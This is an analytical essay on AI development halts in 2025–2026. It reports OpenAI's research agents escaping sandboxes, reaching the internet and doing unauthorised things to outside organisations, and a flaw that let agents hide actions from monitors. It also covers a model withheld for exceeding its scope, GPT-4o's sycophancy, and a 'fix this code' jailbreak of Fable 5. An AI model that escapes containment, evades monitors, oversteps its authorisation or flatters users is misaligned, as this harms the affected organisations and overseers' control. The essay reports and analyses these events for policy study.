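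The halt lasted 11 days. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. Some of these weaknesses let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed what the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October. It also moved frontier training and evaluation into offline environments, which it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

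OpenAI could have run this kind of test before it resumed its evaluations on 7 July. In July, the company repaired a flaw that agents had already used, and agents found another within about a day. In September, it looked for flaws that no agent had yet used in a real incident. The halt made this search safer because the models in training had fewer chances to exploit any remaining flaws.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The search left open the possibility of routes that are hard to exploit, and of easy ones that the monitors would catch. The decision to restart therefore depended heavily on the monitors.

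There was some reason to doubt them. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published results from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, which had found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one of these to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the reviewers hadn't checked the fixes. The review took place earlier in 2026, and it is unclear whether the monitoring weakness was still open on 1 October.

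OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. Until that announcement, people who relied on the company's public statements had good reason to believe training was still paused. By then the company had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it had found while reviewing past records. The review began after the Hugging Face incident, and without that incident many of these organisations might never have learned of the activity.

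### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned for October. The news came out on 28 September, a day before the company's developer conference. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, on 17 November.

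The timing suggests that the schedule didn't determine this decision, since OpenAI gave up an obvious chance to promote a new model at a developer conference. The Preparedness Framework didn't obviously require the decision either, because its levels measure a model's capabilities, and OpenAI's complaint was about this model's behavior.

This halt was, however, much easier than stopping training, because customers who already had GPT-6 Astra could keep using it and the company could work on the next version. Since OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, the public also cannot know whether this was a false halt. The model might have caused serious trouble, or it might merely have annoyed people by doing work they hadn't asked for.

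### How much restraint the halts show

The case for restraint rests mostly on what OpenAI did from August onwards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of cybersecurity concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily. According to Fortune, the company had never before paused any part of its development for safety reasons. The slowdown also took considerable time and resources, since OpenAI delayed its largest run, moved staff to safety and security work, and took on the extra computing for monitors.

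Critics can answer that the company halted late. The table shows how long it took to stop anything after each warning.

| Warning | First halt afterwards | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees agents use a message board and the internet | 5 July | About 40 days |
| 27 June: an alert about scanning inside the research environment | 5 July | 8 days |
| 19 July: an alert about unusual activity linked to the shared server | 19 July | Same day |
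| 6 August: OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is Critical | 7 August | 1 day |
| 20 September: a research model reaches the internet | 20 September | Same day |

The first two delays support the critics, and OpenAI has accepted that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The later delays suggest that it learned from the first two. It has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop or restart a run, and it now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. But the table includes only warnings that somebody saw. A quick response also depends on getting an alert, and after the agents escaped on 8 July, 11 days passed before one led OpenAI to them.

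The objection that OpenAI defined its own halts is harder to answer. The company wrote the threshold for Astra, ran the tests, judged that its safeguards were good enough and chose the day of each restart. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, while applying it to Astra. There may be good reasons to revise a policy that didn't account for such incidents, but a company that can change a rule while deciding whether it has met it is much less constrained than an airline that has to satisfy a regulator.

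The FAA had the power to keep the 737 MAX grounded, and did so for 20 months while reviewers found further faults. METR and Redwood Research also found new weaknesses at OpenAI, but they had no power to delay a restart. A 20-month pause would have been extremely damaging to an AI company. Nobody has shown that OpenAI restarted too soon on 28 August or 1 October, but its judgement that it was ready to restart has received far less scrutiny than Boeing's.

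The size of the halts is also uncertain. OpenAI has said which kinds of work it stopped, but a pause in "certain" training could idle most of its computers or only a few. If OpenAI published what share of its computing was idle and for how long, outsiders could compare the August and September halts with each other and with what other companies do.

OpenAI's treatment of its own staff raises a further doubt. Around the start of October it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak, whose job included working with METR, said his managers told him he was fired for how he had communicated with it, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company had suspected the three of leaking details of how it designs its models. OpenAI said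 that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns (full statement in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026)). The researchers dispute this and say the dismissals have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The question matters for later halts because the failures of June and July were partly failures to pass information on. A team saw the warning signs in late May, and the on-call staff saw some of them again on 27 June, but the people who approved the restart on 7 July did not understand them. New rules on escalation should help if employees who notice something odd are still willing to report it.

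## How much a halt switches off: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o

Most of OpenAI's halts in 2026 stopped work inside the company, so customers hardly noticed them. Halting a product the public already uses is more disruptive, and how much more depends on how selectively the company can switch it off. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its Claude Fable 5 model from every user worldwide because it couldn't withdraw it from only some of them. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI replaced a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within about a day and with little loss to users.

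### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic limited it to defensive work by a small group of vetted organisations. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that blocked requests related to hacking.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around them. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, and he did the same day. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening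 or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Friday 12 June, officials demanded that Anthropic take both models down. A source at Anthropic told Axios the demand came at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. An official said talks had been going on for hours by then. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and took effect immediately. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

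The programmer Simon Willison had set up a script that tried Fable 5 about once a minute. Fable 5 stopped working for him at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). The script got an error message with instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

### The evidence on each side

Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 programs with security flaws, some publicly known and some planted for the test. The model refused to review the code for security issues, but when they wrote "fix this code" instead, it repaired the flaws. The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts for testing the repairs. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn,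 2026) explains that the model has to find a flaw in order to repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where the flaws are.

Anthropic argued on the day of the order that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. It also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

Unnamed officials gave a more alarming account, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If true, the danger was serious, but Moussouris found nothing like it in Amazon's paper, and officials have not said which evidence they meant.

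The two sides also disagree about Anthropic's response. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. Officials already had reasons to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the company had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 for an earlier Mythos model. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China.

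The clearest statement on the record came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. He told a congressional committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who had done the analysis, he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that it didn't need their review.

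### What later tests found

A jailbreak matters much less if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic tested this by giving the same programs to weaker models, and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

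Anthropic had an interest in this result, and nobody else has published the same comparison. Moussouris's reading of the paper supports it. So does an open letter to the government by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, which nearly 150 security leaders signed (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). The letter names several models that can review code in the same way. However, Moussouris said that the other signatories hadn't read Amazon's paper, so they could vouch only for what rival models do, not for the researchers' findings. Anthropic also says that CAISI, which Kessler named as the government's assessor, tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own assessor thought highly of the safeguards the government had acted against, but only Anthropic has reported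 this.

The suspension was therefore probably a false halt, at least as a response to this jailbreak, but the government hasn't published its evaluation and may have had other evidence. CyberScoop mentions a second researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions reports that a Chinese group had gained access. According to Steptoe, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, also said he agreed with the order.

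Officials couldn't know on Friday afternoon how the comparison would turn out. If the trick had opened up Mythos 5's abilities to the public, attackers could have done a great deal of damage over a weekend, and officials had some reason not to rely on Anthropic's word. A halt of two or three days, while CAISI gave Amazon's programs to several models, would have been reasonable. But the test could be done quickly, because it needed only the programs and access to models already on sale, so the time needed for confirmation doesn't explain a halt of eighteen days.

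### How a restriction became a withdrawal

The order allowed American citizens to keep using both models, and foreigners could have used them with a licence. It still led to a withdrawal because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). To keep Fable 5 running for Americans, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality and bar many of its own employees from working on the model.

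Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and the order cut off hospitals and banks that had never asked about hacking. The order also covered Mythos 5, although Anthropic provided that model only to organisations it had vetted, and officials could learn little about those organisations from a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

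The Commerce Department chose this instrument partly because it was quick. The department can tell a single company by private letter that it now needs a licence, without first writing a general rule. But export law gave officials no way to stop only the requests that worried them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the letter was lawful. The department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners of every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as receiving the technology, although users never see the weights and the department had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

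On 12 June, Anthropic could perhaps have kept Fable 5 available for everything except programming by sending every request about code to Opus 4.8 while the government investigated. It had already done something similar with biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model, because Fable 5 could have helped someone make a biological weapon and the company hadn't yet learned to separate dangerous questions from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Nobody has said whether engineers could have made such a change for code in 90 minutes, or whether officials would have accepted it.

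### The new filter

The government restored access in stages, starting with Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. On 26 June it allowed approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 but kept the controls on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. This sequence makes sense if the concern is misuse by strangers, since officials could check a list of organisations but not the general public.

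By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8.

The classifier's main drawback is that it also blocks harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledges that this happens more often than before in routine programming and debugging, but has not said how often. Even a low rate would affect many people, because honest requests far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose one programming request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and the classifier catches 99% of those but also stops 2% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 from attackers and about 20,000 from honest users.

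The classifier's benefit is doubtful too. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the flaws in Amazon's report, and blocked requests now go to that model. If the tests were right, an attacker who triggers the classifier gets much the same answer from the weaker model. For this technique, the classifier mostly helped get the government's consent to the relaunch. It could still be useful if people find a version of the technique that draws out abilities only Fable 5 has.

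During the suspension, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that nobody could fix this jailbreak without making the model worse at programming, because repairing a flaw and finding it are the same skill. Moussouris said the same, and after the relaunch she wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that events had proved her right. They were right that a fix would have a drawback, but it was much smaller than losing the model. The drawback may also shrink. In August Anthropic reported that a more precise biology classifier had cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. It promised similar work on the programming filter, where harmless and harmful requests may be harder to tell apart because they can be word for word the same.

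### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. One side called this one narrow and the other called it a threat to national security. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores a technique on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
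- breadth, or how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn of it.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0, however easy it is to use. Assessors may raise the final level if they think the criteria understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

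Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have scored high at the time, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

The scale would have made it clearer what Friday's argument was about. On Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain from "fix this code" was zero, so the jailbreak was at level 0. If officials were right that it opened up the full abilities of Mythos 5, the gain and the breadth were both large, and the level was probably high or critical. The two sides would still have disagreed, but they could have settled most of the disagreement by running the programs through other models.

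One weakness of measuring the gain against attackers' existing tools is that those tools improve as all companies' models improve, so a jailbreak that would have been alarming last year scores nothing this year. Each company could then truthfully report that its own jailbreaks add little, while attackers as a group get more help every year. The scale is also a draft written by companies whose products it would grade, and it doesn't specify who decides the grade in a dispute.

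A score also doesn't determine what to switch off. Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. But the company may be most exposed before it can confirm anything, as the pharmacy company was between Wednesday and Saturday. A level for suspected jailbreaks, with a temporary restriction, would cover that period.

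### Four days of flattery

GPT-4o shows how much easier a halt can be when a company has a suitable replacement ready. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of the model to ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users. It published a short account on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The second describes an overly agreeable model that flattered people, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

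OpenAI traced the change partly to a new training signal that rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. People tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had some warning before the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some of the expert testers who talked to the model at length said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that measured flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results. It chose to release the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

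The testers were in a similar position to Boisjoly, who sensed a danger before the Challenger launch but couldn't quantify it. The favorable figures were also weaker than they looked. People who tried a flattering model would be expected to like it, so their approval was no evidence against flattery. The testers' unease was vague, but it was the only evidence OpenAI had about the fault.

OpenAI watched the reactions for two days after releasing the update and decided by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The change took effect quickly and removed much, but not all, of the problem. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company didn't want to disrupt the service.

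The GPT-4o rollback would have done little harm even if the complaints had been exaggerated. The update was only a few days old, so hardly anyone could have built anything on it, and people had been using the version that replaced it happily the week before. OpenAI gave up some improvements, such as more recent training data, but could add them again later.

However, a rollback leaves any older fault in place. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged him. He died on 11 April, two weeks before the faulty update. OpenAI denies responsibility. If the allegation is true, the version OpenAI restored also had a dangerous tendency to agree with people, and the quick rollback may have made the problem look more fully solved than it was.

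### Removing a model that people were used to

Just over three months later, OpenAI found GPT-4o much harder to remove. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it took GPT-4o and other older models out of ChatGPT, although software developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products. OpenAI did this because it thought the new model was better, not in response to danger. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. The chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and it returned within days. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, and that abruptly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

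In April, OpenAI replaced a version of GPT-4o that was a few days old with one that users already knew. The August change took away a model they had known for 15 months and gave them GPT-5, which felt unfamiliar. GPT-5 may well have been better at most tasks, but it wasn't a substitute for these users.

This attachment would also make a halt for safety harder. People missed GPT-4o's warmth, among other things, and a model that agrees with its users too readily is likely to seem warm. The users most at risk from such a fault might therefore object most strongly to its removal. A sudden withdrawal could also hurt them, which gives a company a reason to act while a model is still new.

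OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It gave two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people, but most of the others had already moved on by themselves. Waiting for users to leave gradually works for an outdated product, but not when the danger is growing.

### Broad halts are fast and narrow ones are slow

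The cases suggest that hurried halts often switch off too much because anyone who has to act the same afternoon can use only the tools that already exist. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within five hours of the order, but building a filter for the behaviour that had caused the trouble took up to two and a half weeks.

| Means | Time in these cases | What keeps running | What it requires | Main weakness |
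|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Begins before the danger appears | The existing product, for everyone still waiting | A measurement that would reveal the fault | Early users may like the fault |
| Restriction | Hours for GPT-4o's instructions, up to 18 days for Fable 5's filter | All other users or uses | A way to tell users or requests apart | It blocks harmless uses, and some people get around it |
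| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | The whole service, in an older version | An older version that works | Both versions may share the fault |
| Withdrawal | Under five hours for Fable 5 | Only other products | Control over access | Everyone who relies on the product loses it |

A company can also use several of these measures in turn. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on Sunday night because the rollback would take longer, then replaced the whole version. The Fable 5 halt began broadly and narrowed as the filter became available, first for approved organisations and then for everyone. Either sequence protects people during the hours or days before the better measure is ready.

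*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) described most of these methods when there were few examples to learn from. It divided the work into preparation, monitoring, carrying out the correction and recovery afterwards. The later cases support its emphasis on preparation, since OpenAI had an older version to return to and Anthropic had no way to separate its users. The paper also advised arranging fallbacks beforehand. Anthropic now has an automatic fallback that sends a single blocked question to a weaker model and lets the rest of the conversation continue, a much narrower restriction than banning a whole category of users or uses.

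Governments have also become more involved in staged release, the earliest of these measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before its public release. After the suspension of Fable 5, OpenAI gave officials a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this preview as mandatory. A problem found during a preview is far less disruptive to fix, because no customer has the model yet. But the government had known Fable 5's release date in advance and hadn't objected, according to a source close to Anthropic. A preview helps only if someone uses it to look for the kind of bypass that Amazon found in two days.

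### Models that nobody can recall

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with a copy can remove its filters and ignore a rollback or withdrawal. The developer can ask the companies that host the model to stop, which may keep it from casual users but not from determined ones. Staged release works only before the weights are published. A developer can first offer the model through its own service for some months, while it can still restrict or withdraw access, and then publish the weights if no serious problems appear.

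Public weights also weaken halts of other models. The American order had no effect on Chinese models that anyone can download, and Stamos argued in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that these were not far behind Fable 5 at analysing security flaws. If he was right, halting Fable 5 took the best tool away from defenders who followed the law but did little to hinder attackers. This lowers L in the rule that compares C with L, because a halt prevents only the harm that people couldn't do by other means. L would fall less if the halted model were far ahead of every public one, as officials believed Mythos 5 was.

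When nobody can switch a model off, people can still reduce the damage it could do. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an early Mythos model to a dozen American companies so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. In effect, this increased the time before harm could occur, without a halt.

### Services that others have built on

Withdrawal is least suitable when other organisations have built the model into their own services. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warned that a company might be using Fable 5 without realising it, because some software switches to the newest model automatically. It recommended finding everywhere the model was in use and deciding where to send those requests instead. It also warned that a substitute might need its own checks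 before a company could use it for the same work.

These firms were fairly lucky because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it, and Opus 4.8 was still available. A similar order a year after release could have stopped customer service, programming and medical paperwork at thousands of organisations on a Friday evening. Officials who foresaw this might hesitate to act on a real danger, much as O'Brien and colleagues feared companies would.

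A rollback or a switch to a weaker model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because software that relies on the exact form of a model's answers can break when the model changes, even if the replacement is good. Customers can test for this by running their systems on the fallback for a day every few months. The pharmacy chain could do this on a quiet Sunday, with staff on hand to answer questions, and learn before any emergency whether its customers can manage without the latest version.

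## Competition as a source of time pressure

A good fallback keeps customers supplied during a halt, but they may still leave for a competitor. Even in the vitamin D case, where harm would take months, the pharmacy company may have only days to decide because a rival is about to launch a similar assistant. The national pharmacy chain will sign with whichever company has the better product running that week.

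The company will demand more evidence of a fault before it halts if halting could lose business to a rival. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of a fault was enough to justify a $20,000 rollback that would prevent $400,000 of harm. If the rollback also brings a 10% chance of losing a $1 million contract to the rival, it costs $120,000 on average, and the chance of a fault must reach 30% to justify it. If the rival had to halt too, the threshold would fall back to 5%.

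### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competition could push teams to skimp on safety as they race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

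A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, and that all n teams choose the same s. A team that raises its safety by a small amount d gains in the cases where it wins, which is 1/n of the time, so the benefit is d/n. But its chance of winning falls by d/μ, and each lost win costs it e × s. The two effects balance when

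s = μ / (ne)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams lower safety because each team wins less often and so benefits less from its own precautions, while a precaution reduces its chance of winning by as much as before.

If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses a safety level of s = skill / (ne − e + 1). A weak team realises it can win only by reducing safety.

If every team knows every other team's skill, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The runner-up can overtake the leader by setting its safety slightly more than Δ below the leader's, and it will want to if the leader's safety is above Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e. When the top two teams are equally skilled, the winner takes no precautions.

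The table gives the risk of disaster when e is 1.

| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own skill | Teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that more teams, more enmity between them and more knowledge about their skill can all increase the danger, and that the danger is greater when cutting corners matters more than skill. Their formulas allow exceptions, including cases where more knowledge lowers the risk. With two teams, and with enmity (e) and the relative importance of skill (μ) both set at 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own skill and 67% if they also know each other's.

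The model leaves out a great deal. Each team decides once, so none can stop after a warning and start again later. Teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are, while real companies disagree about this. One winner takes everything, whereas several AI companies now sell similar products. Precautions only slow a team down in the model, but some real customers will pay more for a product they trust. There are no regulators or agreements. The model can explain why competition pushes companies to be less cautious, but its percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts.

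### Shorter tests in 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for serious risks, compared with several months for earlier ones. Eight people familiar with the testing said it had become less thorough as the company tried to keep its competitive edge. Some testers had less than a week with the o3 model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the tests.

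OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, which tested o3 before its release, cautioned that it had done so in a relatively short time and with simple tools, so the model might be capable of more than the tests had shown.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental.

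A shorter test isn't necessarily worse, since a computer can run in an afternoon tests that took people weeks in 2023. The sources for the most serious claims were also anonymous, and none showed that a hurried test had missed a danger that a longer one would have caught. But automation helps mainly with questions somebody has already thought of. If a tester needs two months to think of the right question, faster computers may not help much.

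OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework that same month to account for competitive pressure. The framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to stop training a model whose abilities exceeded the company's power to control it. The company argues in its new policy, which Axios quotes, that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

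Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* gives the reasons of two people involved. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company had hoped its promises would lead to a treaty or a law, but they hadn't. He thought a company that simply stopped would lose credibility on risk, and that staying at the frontier let Anthropic do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent this kind of policy, said the old commitments had created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal assessments, without making anyone much safer.

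Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, accepted that the reasoning made sense on its own terms but called the change disquieting. He thought it showed that voluntary commitments don't work. He also objected to Anthropic's claim that it "cannot" make some commitments alone, arguing that "will not" would be more accurate.

Anthropic's argument is better for some dangers than for others. It works for misuse that a rival's model would make just as easy, as in the dispute over Fable 5. But from April, Anthropic's own agents broke into other people's systems during tests, and stopping those tests would have prevented the damage whatever rivals did.

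As the policy's one exception, Anthropic says it will hold itself to the original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals. This kind of promise gives the least protection when the race is closest. It is close to what the race model predicts for a leader that knows its rivals' skill, since Δ/e allows more safety as the gap grows.

### The delays of November 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic halted part of its work without the pledge. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, its chief executive announced several measures in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

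- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved.
- It limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.
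- It set a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time the company won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but may use it for safety work.

Some reports conflated the pause in pretraining with the pause in releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a release, but the passage from the essay reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) applies the six weeks to pretraining. The pause in releases depends on better classifiers, and Anthropic gave no date for it.

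Amodei said Anthropic had decided to require better alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend) and better protection of its model weights before training its next generation of models. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others were about to follow. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

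The essay calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up half its lead. But the company kept selling new products that autumn, and Scripps News points out that it had updated its Mythos and Fable models in the preceding months.

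### One delay or two

Five weeks earlier, in its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic had told investors that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Hindustan Times notes that the company also warned in the prospectus that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's blog post, argues, probably correctly, that the prospectus and the essay describe the same delay. Both concern the pretraining of the next frontier model, both cite the security of the weights, and "at least six weeks" fits "more than a month". The prospectus appeared just before the November start date that the company gave up. If there had been two delays in one autumn, Amodei would have had good reason to mention both. But the essay also cites alignment, and Anthropic doesn't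 seem to have said publicly that the delays are the same.

The delay is more believable if the statements about it are in the prospectus, because a company can face legal claims over a false statement there. Anthropic also chose the delay before the share sale, when it could only worry buyers. But the essay presented a decision at least five weeks old as news.

The share price is also hard to interpret, because investors could already have read about the delay. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November and closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to the Associated Press story on WPXI. The week before, they had dipped below the offering price of $83 (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes at the close on 30 November, according to Tech Trenches, so funds that track those indexes had to buy it. The rise fits the view that the announcement did Anthropic no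 harm with investors, but it doesn't measure what Anthropic lost by waiting six weeks.

### Self-serving or futile

Tech Trenches mainly complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Outsiders never saw the original date, won't see training begin and can't judge whether the security work is finished. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic would have spent the time refining finished models anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a false claim this public. An embedded evaluator could settle the matter by confirming the planned date, the actual date and what the computers did in between.

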